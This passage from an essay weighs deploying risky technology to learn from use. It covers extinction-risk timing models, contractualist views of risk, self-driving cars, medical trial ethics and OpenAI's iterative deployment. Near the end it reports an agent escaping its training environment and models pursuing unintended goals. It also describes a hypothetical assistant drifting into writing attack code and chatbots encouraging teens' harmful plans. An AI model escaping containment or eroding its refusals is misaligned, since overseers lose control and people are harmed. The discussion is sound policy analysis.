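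A second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. If wellbeing levels off as consumption rises, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Making consumption infinite overnight raises it only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because lives gained, unlike extra income, count in full against lives risked.

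Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in ‘The AI Dilemma’, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the program that produced the results. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases where the original results had shown that it was better not to pause.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on whether to wait, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. The 2003 paper had also given more weight to speed on that view. About 170,000 people die every day, so delay is not safe either, and Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People now have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In that case, launching it immediately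 raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, the limit is far lower. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400, and k the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

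(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A discount rate of 3% lengthens the waits, because it reduces the weight given to the centuries of extra life more than the weight given to the danger of dying soon. The waits in the top row become 2.6 and 11 years. But if life after the launch is also much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch.

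In more elaborate versions of the model, the best policy is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, while researchers examine the actual system. This does not support premise 2, because safety in the model improves through research and testing before the launch (lab learning), and the launch itself either succeeds or kills everyone. The case for haste rests on the benefits of superintelligence, such as an end to ageing and disease, a better life and protection from other dangers, not on lessons from its use.

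In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. A critic in an online discussion of the paper expected people to quote it loosely in favour of acceleration, despite its caveats. The reply was that concern for existing people is only one component of a more plausible view. Bostrom also writes that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

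Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can easily look rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The people deciding whether to launch may also be older or more impatient than the people they would expose to the risk.

Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of people killed. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 people in every 100 would pass the simple test, because the four survivors would each be expected to live 1,400 years, raising average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each additional year of life, and he considers giving priority to people who are worse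 off, but neither change gives anyone a right not to be killed.

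## Whether people may be put at risk for others' later benefit

In the earlier example, releasing a car now that starts out 10% more dangerous than the average driver causes 50 additional deaths in five years and prevents 100 in the following two. Suppose everyone knows these figures are right, so premise 4 holds. Premise 5 can still fail, because the 50 people killed and the 100 saved are mostly different people, and hardly any of the 50 agreed to take the risk.

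### The claims of those who die from delay

If everyone waits, the 100 will die in ordinary crashes, and each of them has as much to lose as any of the 50. A regulator who refuses the release for the sake of the 50 must be able to justify that decision to the 100 as well. Nobody can name the members of either group in advance.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) answers a version of this argument used against research on the ethics of self-driving cars. Critics say that anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime, and Goodall considers this perhaps the strongest of nine criticisms. Goodall replies, in part, that the safety benefits were still speculative because no self-driving car had yet driven far enough to prove them. Waymo's injury record has since weakened that reply for cars that are already safer than human drivers. The reply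 still applies to a car that starts out less safe than human drivers and is only expected to improve.

Goodall also observes that people give too much weight to frightening risks, such as a nuclear meltdown, and too little to traffic deaths. This doesn't justify the extra weight, but public opinion matters in practice if a loss of trust stops the technology.

One can favor saving the greater number without adding up people's welfare. In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning defends saving the larger of two groups, with some qualifications, from the premise that everyone affected has a claim to a say in the decision. But the argument concerns rescuers who can't save everyone, whereas a developer endangers people who would otherwise have been safe, usually without giving them a say.

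### Doing harm and using people

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard imagines a self-driving car taking an injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die of the injuries, and if it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, although one person dies either way. By the same reasoning, a company's duty not to cause the 50 deaths is stronger than its duty to prevent the 100 that human drivers would cause.

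Woollard adds that it is unsettled how this constraint applies to a machine that may not be a moral agent. Still, a developer can hardly claim that the car's crashes are like lightning strikes, which violate nobody's rights, because people decided to put the car on the road.

A constraint against doing harm can't forbid every risk. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that most philosophers would reject a theory of risk that ruled out driving. Learner drivers are probably the best precedent for the argument from learning, since they are more dangerous than average and society lets them practise on public roads because they will drive better later. But they practise under supervision, and nearly everyone has either been a learner or depends on people who were. Pedestrians have no such reciprocal relationship with a car company. The precedent therefore supports testing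 with a trained person at the wheel much better than it supports selling an unfinished car.

Most people who accept the constraint would still allow some harm to prevent a catastrophe, so in practice it raises the number of lives that deployment has to save for each death it causes. Saving thirty might be enough where saving two might not, but nobody has a good way of setting the number.

Critics can also object that a company that releases a car to learn from its failures is using the people those failures hurt. This objection doesn't apply to Musk's 2016 argument, in which the company releases the car because it is already safer than a human driver and gains nothing from a crash. A defender of learning through deployment can reply that engineers need the failures but not the injuries. When Waymo's operators prevented a collision, for example, the company learned from it by simulating what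 the car would have done if they hadn't intervened. A developer who would be delighted if nobody got hurt isn't using anyone's death as a means.

That reply seems right about the deaths, but it doesn't cover the exposure to risk. The company wants its car to meet real pedestrians because a test track lacks their unpredictable behaviour, so the pedestrians are taking part in the car's learning whether they know it or not.

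### What each person could accept

Contractualism is the main attempt to judge such policies without adding up gains and losses across people. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if the principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a principle only because of how it would affect them individually, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob can reject a principle that allows this, because none of the ten million has nearly as strong an objection to forbidding it.

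Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a policy that creates only a risk of harm. On the *ex ante* view, people judge the policy by their own prospects beforehand, so they discount a possible death by how unlikely it is. On the *ex post* view, the objection belongs to whoever the policy will end up harming, and it counts in full even if nobody yet knows who that is.

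Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes this example and then criticises it. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. Anyone choosing for a single child would take the risky vaccine, and Frick argues that choosing for a million children is making that same choice a million times. On the ex post view, the children who die would have a stronger objection than any child with a paralysed leg, so everyone should get the safe vaccine, which seems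 wrong to most people.

Rüger answers with a case in which the ex ante view looks worse. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, injuring each hostage inside and reducing their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both views require you to save her. If the boxes are painted so that you can't see who is in which, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should change what you ought to do.

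*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes another objection, which concerns a rule that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments against their will. Before anyone is picked, the rule might improve everyone's prospects, because medical progress would benefit them all and few would be picked. Frick replies that researchers must be able to justify each step to each person at the time they take it, as well as the rule as a whole, and that they can't justify an experiment to an unwilling subject who is about to undergo it.

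Under Frick's test, what a company learns by deploying the car can undermine its justification for deploying it. On the first day, nobody knows whom the car will hit, and each pedestrian's risk is tiny. If engineers then discover that the car often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, the company knows who is in danger, and it can no longer tell wheelchair users that their own prospects justify letting the car drive near them before the fault is fixed. A company that relies on the ex ante view therefore has to act immediately on what it learns, even if only by keeping the car away from some places.

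*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections only for objective chance, not for ignorance. On that view, wheelchair users may have had a stronger objection from the first day, because the fault already existed. Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but also lets people object to the risks they had to live with, even if nothing happened to them. Someone narrowly missed by a badly tested car would then have a complaint too.

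### How the two views divide on self-driving cars

If the 50 additional deaths and the 100 prevented ones occur in a region of a million people who share the risk equally, each resident's chance of dying rises by 5 in 100,000 over the first five years and falls by 10 in 100,000 over the next two. Anyone who stays all seven years gains on balance. People who move away after year 5 bear only the added risk, but it is smaller than the added risk new arrivals in year 6 would face if everyone had waited. On the ex ante view, the release is permissible.

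The ex post view does not necessarily forbid deploying AI now, even though some people will die as a result. People will also die if everyone waits, so the strongest objections on both sides are equally strong. Endörfer discusses ambulances, which may ignore traffic rules although they sometimes kill people. If speeding ambulances kill one person and slow ones would let two patients die, the second patient can complain that a ban on speeding would give her life no weight. Some contractualists accept this as a reason to let numbers break the tie, but others don't.

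The verdicts depend on how the risk is distributed. Suppose all 50 early deaths fall on 100,000 people who never use cars, and all the later benefits go to the other 900,000. Each person in the smaller group faces an extra risk of 50 in 100,000, while the risk to each person in the larger group falls by about 11 in 100,000. The totals are the same, but on the ex ante view the smaller group can now reject the release.

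| Release | Judged by prospects beforehand | Judged by outcomes for those who lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers everyone's risk from the first day | Permissible | Permissible if numbers can break ties |
| Costs 50 lives, then saves 100, with the risk shared equally | Permissible | Permissible if numbers can break ties |
| Same totals, but all the early deaths fall on people without cars | Not permissible | As above, unless the unfairness is itself an objection |
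| Costs 1,000 lives for a 5% chance of saving 30,000, shared equally | Permissible | Probably not permissible |
| Saves no lives but makes travel cheaper, and kills a few people | Permissible if the risk is small enough | Not permissible |

The gamble on saving 30,000 lives resembles the first example in the section on weighing harm against later gains, where the break-even probability was about 4%. If everyone shares the risks and benefits equally, the ex ante view gives the same result as that calculation. On Endörfer's version of the ex post view, a harm counts in full if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. The 1,000 deaths meet that test, but the later gain probably won't happen. Someone who accepts that view should therefore demand much stronger evidence for premise 3 than a favourable expected value requires.

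The ex post view has a reputation for forbidding too much, and it would rule out much ordinary travel. But the ex ante view gives more protection to a minority that bears most of the danger. Bognar, in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, argues against using contractualism at all for public trade-offs such as epidemic lockdowns. Even someone who accepts neither view can conclude from the debate that a developer should report who bears the risk as well as the total risk.

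### Cyclists, pedestrians and passengers

Goodall's remaining reply, which cites the philosopher Patrick Lin, is that society might not accept fewer road deaths overall if more cyclists died. Waymo's own figures show large reductions in injuries for cyclists and pedestrians, so nothing suggests that this is happening with its taxis. But manufacturers may have a reason to shift risk onto people outside the car. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which passengers had an incentive to prefer cars that protect them whatever the risk to others. A car that serves this preference puts more of the risk on vulnerable road users, for example by passing cyclists too closely.

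Even if everyone else gains more lives than the cyclists lose, the car could often be programmed differently with little loss of benefit. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. Cyclists can therefore insist that the car give them more room before anyone asks them to accept more deaths. Software designed by Geisslinger and colleagues weighs the total risk against how equally people share it, how bad the worst outcome would be and who is responsible for the danger. It also sets a maximum acceptable risk, so the car stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would exceed that limit.

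Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* argues that by default the people using the car should bear more of the risk than innocent outsiders. In one case, Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control and can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry isn't to blame, but unlike Janey, he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew might endanger somebody, even though he had reasonable alternatives. Kauppinen concludes that the car should be programmed to crash into the ravine, or at least to put more of the risk on Jerry.

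Critics object that Jerry acted no differently from other users and was just unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may excuse Jerry from blame, but it doesn't make it fair to shift the harm to Janey. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a developer that releases an unfinished system, because the developer chose the risk for many people and expects to profit.

Car companies may not adopt this rule voluntarily. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms probably would not follow an ethical restriction that lowers their profits, because they usually design products around what customers want. If buyers avoid cars that might sacrifice them, safer cars will also spread more slowly, and more people may die in the meantime.

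Kauppinen sees another drawback to automation. When a crash is unavoidable, a driver may owe reckless partygoers who run into the road different treatment from marathon runners misled by a bad sign. A human driver can often tell the two groups apart, but software can't do so reliably. Kauppinen treats this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they mix with people, to be weighed against the fall in total harm. The reason seems weak if the cars prevent most injury crashes, because such dilemmas must be rare.

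### What medical research requires

Medical researchers have long exposed some people to risk to benefit others later. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why society demands a decade of trials for a new cancer drug but let Apple launch the iPhone without any. The question comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who regards introducing a new technology as a social experiment.

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, compares three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments, the Declaration of Helsinki, and the American Common Rule. Together they require researchers to obtain informed consent, submit their plans to an independent committee and minimise the risks. Researchers must also monitor the results, stop if the harm becomes too great and let participants leave. Under the Nuremberg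 Code they have to show that they can't get the knowledge in another way, which is much the same as premise 2. The Declaration of Helsinki puts the rights and interests of participants above the search for knowledge.

Trials that compare treatments usually have to meet a further requirement, called equipoise, which means that experts must be truly uncertain which treatment is better. A doctor who knows that one treatment is worse shouldn't assign patients to it just to measure how much worse. A trial of a self-driving car that might be safer than a human driver could meet this standard, but a trial of one that its developer knows is 10% more dangerous can't.

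Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine, are a closer match for the argument from learning. The volunteers would be safer not taking part, and the benefit goes mostly to others. Medical researchers do therefore sometimes accept harm now for the sake of lessons later, but only with volunteers who understand the risk, and only for infections that doctors can treat or that are very unlikely to kill them. A developer who cites these trials as a precedent has to explain what replaces the volunteers' consent.

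### Conditions for experimental technology

Van de Poel thinks individual consent can't simply carry over to technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new technology will affect, and asking them all would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to society. The information they need may not exist yet either. He therefore proposes 16 conditions, drawn from four principles of medical ethics:

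- To avoid harm, there must be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. The people in charge must monitor the experiment, be able and willing to change or stop it, contain the risks and expand deliberately. They must also avoid locking society into the technology or weakening its ability to cope with surprises.
- To do good, it must be reasonable to expect social benefits, and it must be clear who is responsible for what.
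- To respect autonomy, the people affected must receive information, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it.
- To be fair, the experiment must distribute hazards and benefits justly and either exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or particularly benefit them. Harm must be reversible, or else the victims must receive compensation.

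The conditions don't require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks, because van de Poel thinks nobody knows enough at the start to compare them. Premise 4 therefore matters much less in this framework, while premise 2 is one of its conditions. He treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override. That is sensible, but it lets a developer argue that the benefits are important enough to override any inconvenient condition.

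| | Drug trial | Human challenge trial | Pedestrian near a test car | Teenager using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there another way to learn? | Usually not, after laboratory and animal tests | Often, but more slowly | For many faults, on a closed track | For some faults, but slow effects need real users |
| Does the person know the risk? | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Partly, if they read the warnings |
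| Who approves it? | Ethics committee and regulator | Ethics committee, sometimes a regulator | A state agency, in California | Often only the company |
| Can the person withdraw? | Yes | Yes, but the infection remains | Only by avoiding the streets | Yes, unless they have come to depend on it |
| Are vulnerable people protected? | Special rules for children | Healthy adults only | Children and old people use the same streets | The user is a minor |
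| Does the person benefit? | Possibly | Little, apart from payment | Only if a safer car arrives later | Often, from using it |

The pedestrian never agreed to the risk, but public permission can partly substitute for consent. California let Cruise run driverless taxis and ordered them off the streets in 2023, which roughly matches van de Poel's requirements of approval by a legitimate body and a willingness to stop. He accepts that a majority could approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people, and relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent it. The pedestrian's limited ability to withdraw is therefore a serious gap in that protection. A company can narrow it by keeping early tests away from schools and hospitals, and by leaving trained staff in the cars until the evidence supports removing them.

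The teenager's consent in opening an account carries less weight than it seems to, because a minor may not understand that a chatbot can encourage a harmful plan, and may be the person least able to stop once the harm is apparent. Families have already sued chatbot companies over such cases. But the teenager also benefits directly, and the company can change or withdraw the chatbot within hours. The most important conditions in the teenager's case are probably extra protection and independent approval, and neither would prevent the company from learning from adult users.

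One government's approval also can't cover everyone at risk. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers in another country, nobody there will have had a say in the agent's release.

### Whether compensation can replace consent

Endörfer examines compensation through the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people in his position each had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten injuries were expected. Airlines could pay $500,000 to each injured person, which is supposed to compensate them fully, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and owe Jeb nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million.

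On the ex ante view, someone who doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer either scheme, and would accept a dollar in advance instead of the insurance. Endörfer considers it callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents settled the matter. On the ex post view, the airlines owe him the larger sum, and paying it makes air travel permissible despite the injuries. The same would hold for a test car that breaks a pedestrian's leg, if money can make up for the injury.

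Defenders of the ex ante view reply that people do mind risk and would want the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. This isn't entirely convincing, because paying ten million people $10,000 each would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million. Endörfer says that only each payer's own share matters, but even if 100 million passengers split the bill, each would owe $1,000 and so have a good reason to insist on insurance.

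Compensation also doesn't make every risk permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a six-chamber gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger and pay for any injury. Doing this would be wrong however much the shooter paid, because it treats the stranger's body as something the shooter may use for a fee. A company that knows about a dangerous fault, leaves it in place and sets aside money for the victims is uncomfortably similar to the shooter. If a company has taken all reasonable precautions and the remaining risk is small, its position is more like the airlines'.

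None of this helps the 50 people who die in the example, since a payment to their families compensates only the families. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view can be very demanding when deaths are involved, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over residential areas, especially where people are too poor to fly. Unless the number of people on each side can break the tie, a defender of early release would have to rely on the victims' prospects before the release or on their consent, which most of them never gave.

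For injuries that money can repair, a developer could promise before release to pay anyone its system hurts, without requiring proof of negligence. Victims would then not bear the financial loss from harms whose lessons benefit other people, and the developer might also have more reason to be careful. The promise would help a chatbot user much less, because they might spend years trying to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

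## The case for releasing frontier AI models to learn from use

OpenAI has defended iterative deployment in writing since 2023, and its statements contain the most developed version of the argument from learning for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI said a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. It planned to release successively more powerful systems, so that people would encounter each one while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI thought most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred quick feedback from use to planning "in a vacuum". It also wanted to avoid situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right.

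Releases can help malicious people, disrupt society and speed up an unsafe race between developers. In the same text, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans around continuous deployment if such harms came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't name any measurement that would show this had happened.

### Why small steps matter

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) makes the argument more confidently. If AGI arrives in one jump, developers can only practice for it by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. If AI improves continuously, today's model resembles the next one, and developers make the next one safe by learning from today's. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

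In its strongest form, the argument for release is that a very capable model will do less damage if people have already dealt with earlier ones. Unlike the argument for cars, it doesn't depend on a safer system arriving sooner. Suppose a laboratory will have a very capable model in two years whatever it releases before then. Withholding the models in between prevents some small harms, but engineers, the police and everyone else then face the very capable model without any practice. A bank that has dealt with three generations of AI-written fraud is probably better prepared for the fourth.

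The argument is weak where it assumes that the very capable model will arrive on the same date whatever the laboratory releases before then. The laboratory is building that model and could build it later. Its releases also affect the date, because they bring in money and attention. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, describes the release of ChatGPT as a starting gun that set off far more spending on AI across the industry and brought OpenAI a great deal of capital. If releasing the early models moves the very capable one from year three to year two, there is one less year to prepare, and the lessons from those releases have to make up for it.

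### Three benefits

OpenAI claimed in a 2025 statement that iterative deployment improves its understanding of safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. Only the first claim is the argument from learning set out in the five premises.

It is also where premise 2 is most plausible. A company can hire experts to attack its model, but it can't test the model on a representative sample of fraudsters or foresee what millions of people will try. OpenAI gave a weaker reason for release in 2023, writing that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to have such models, but researchers can study them in the laboratory without the company selling them.

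The second benefit is that people outside the company learn. Even if the model never changes, schools can rewrite their exams and software maintainers can fix security holes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) treats this as part of society's resilience. As models get better at hacking, he wants people to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He also wants defences that work against any pathogen, in case a model makes it easier to create a new one. Neither example requires a general release. A company can give maintainers the model before attackers get it, and researchers don't develop defences against pathogens by observing how the public uses a model.

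Altman adds that society and technology evolve together and that this takes time, so the benefit depends on the time between releases. If a school system needs two years to change its exams and a better model comes out every three months, eight more models will have arrived by the time it has adapted to the first.

People can also adapt to some AI abilities they have only heard about. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives the example of image generators: anyone who knows that a model can produce convincing fake photographs can be suspicious of photographs, even if the model isn't publicly available. People learn less from reading about a tool than from using it, and OpenAI's 2023 case for release relies on personal experience. But disclosure causes much less harm than release, so it is worth trying first when an ability is dangerous.

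The third benefit is that users gain from the first day, whether or not developers learn anything from the release. OpenAI expected in 2023 that wide access would also spread power more evenly. In a later statement, it wrote that no company or oligopoly should control the economy, but also that the balance of power is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands. Altman, too, can imagine periods when OpenAI has to limit what users can do to improve resilience. These considerations belong in premise 4, as present benefits to weigh against present harm.

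### The dispute over GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, OpenAI at first withheld the full model and its source code for fear of misuse, but let a few news outlets try a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released a partial version and, months later, the full model.

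In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", which it associated with expecting a sudden jump to AGI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, objected that the company was rewriting its history. He said OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in steps and sharing lessons at each one, and that none of the caution had been based on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

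Brundage seems to be right about the history, since Altman wrote in April 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Altman also called that worry "misplaced", which is harder to judge. If OpenAI had correctly estimated a 5% chance of serious misuse, holding the model back would still have looked silly afterwards 19 times out of 20. As Mowshowitz points out, the critics wanted the full model published at once, when nobody knew what it would do. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI find out that the model was harmless while it could still be turned off.

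Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He feared a rule under which a company keeps releasing models unless people who worry about them have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If some dangers come to light only in public use, as premise 2 holds, nobody can have overwhelming evidence of them before the release. A developer who accepts both the rule and the premise will always release, however dangerous the model is. To avoid this, the developer has to accept weaker evidence as a reason to wait, such as a worrying test result that experts can't explain.

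OpenAI's written principles don't include the rule Brundage feared. In April 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to give users wide latitude but has a responsibility to minimise harm, so it will err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence comes in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's dangers, still told Nolan that OpenAI was experimenting recklessly on the public in a way no other industry could. That overstates the contrast with other industries. Tesla's customers have long supervised unfinished software on public roads, although California at least had the power to order Cruise's taxis off its streets.

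### How the comparison with cars comes out

The five premises fit frontier models less neatly than they fit cars. Premise 1 is hard to assess because most uses of a model have no known baseline. Premise 2 is plausible for misuse and slow social effects, but weaker for dangerous abilities that testers can look for. Premise 3 depends on whether lessons from one model still apply to a more capable one. Whether premise 4 holds depends on the alternative, which might be the same capable model with less preparation or a later one with more research behind it. OpenAI has written least about premise 5. In its 2025 statement, it leaves societies to find democratic ways of deciding such trade-offs, but for now the company mostly decides for itself when to release.

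| | Self-driving car | Frontier model on the company's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human crash rate per mile | Different for each use, and often unknown |
| Task | Driving | Whatever users ask for |
| Effect of a new version | Mostly the same task, done better | New abilities as well as repairs |
| Counting harm | Crashes are visible, and many are reportable | Many victims don't know that a model was involved |
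| Quick updates | Yes, for software faults | Yes |
| Central withdrawal | Yes for a taxi fleet, harder for cars people own | Yes, unless somebody has copied the model |
| Monitoring | The car's own sensors and crash reports | The company can search use across the whole service |

Some harms cannot be compared with an earlier rate because the activity that causes them is new. People can compare robotaxis with a century of human driving, but a few years ago no AI agents worked unsupervised for days, so nobody can say whether they exceed their instructions unusually often.

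In the lower rows, models have the advantage, at least over cars that belong to customers. The developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, or switch it off. But nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mowshowitz would therefore allow much bolder releases of hosted models than of models whose weights anyone can download.

Developers can also know exactly which version they tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that models such as ChatGPT and Claude do not learn from their conversations. Engineers collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it, so "learning from use" means the company learns. The test results stay valid until the next version is released.

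That would change if models kept learning while deployed. AIGI imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write attack code. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when users object, and after six months it may no longer refuse the people it should. AIGI compares this to a car that rebuilds its engine after passing its driving test. In January 2026, AIGI thought frontier models were still some way from learning like this.

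Wide release helps a company find faults quickly, but it also lets those faults harm many people before they are fixed. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day, and a new fault makes one in ten million go seriously wrong. That is about 100 cases a day, so a company looking for them could notice a pattern almost immediately. If the repair took two weeks, about 1,400 people would be harmed in that time. If the company had first released the new version to 1% of its users, it would have seen about one case a day, or 14 in two weeks, which is probably enough to notice the pattern.

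### Whether lessons carry over to a more capable model

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also described models that reason step by step before answering as a new paradigm, which it wanted to study in use. That fits awkwardly with the idea of smooth progress. Mowshowitz counts these models, along with GPT-3 and GPT-4, among the models that felt like jumps. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when existing precautions stop working. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next.

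Even smooth progress can produce a sudden danger. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, all of which have to succeed, and a model's chance of completing each step improves steadily with each version.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A company watching how people used the first model would have seen almost no successful attacks. Two versions later, more than a third of attacks succeed. The company's experience would still have some value for the later model if it had recorded the failed attempts and how far they got.

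Repairs may not carry over to the next model either. Suppose each new model brings 40 new faults, and engineers repair 80% of a model's faults while the public uses it. If every repair also works in the next model, the number of faults at release settles at about 50. If only half the repairs do, it settles at about 100. But each fault can do more damage in a more capable model. If the damage per fault doubles with every model, total harm doubles even though the number of faults stays the same and the company keeps learning. For premise 3 to hold, repairs have to reduce the number of faults faster than the damage per fault grows. That is harder still if, as Wentworth worries, some repairs only hide the problem.

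The lessons still have some value, since methods for spotting fraud rings or responding to an emergency probably transfer better than a fix for one particular trick. Despite these objections, Mowshowitz agreed in 2025 that releasing models was helpful on balance, with proper precautions. He held that the policy can be great only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

### Danger before release

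METR argues that a powerful AI model can be dangerous as soon as it exists, even if the public never uses it. Thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals nobody intended while the company tests it or uses it internally. METR considers training less reversible than release, because switching off public access ends the misuse that depended on it, but stopping a training run leaves a model that somebody can still steal. It accepts that tests before release prevent many harms, but wants companies to test before wide internal use as well, protect the weights better and tell the public more.

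Some of the danger from a model exists before its release, so withholding it from the public avoids less harm than it seems to. But learning from public use can justify only the release. A company that wants to train a more capable model needs a separate justification for the risk of training it.

Sam Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI should neither train nor deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Constantin adds that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

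### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as explaining that the limits can rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

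According to Constantin, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

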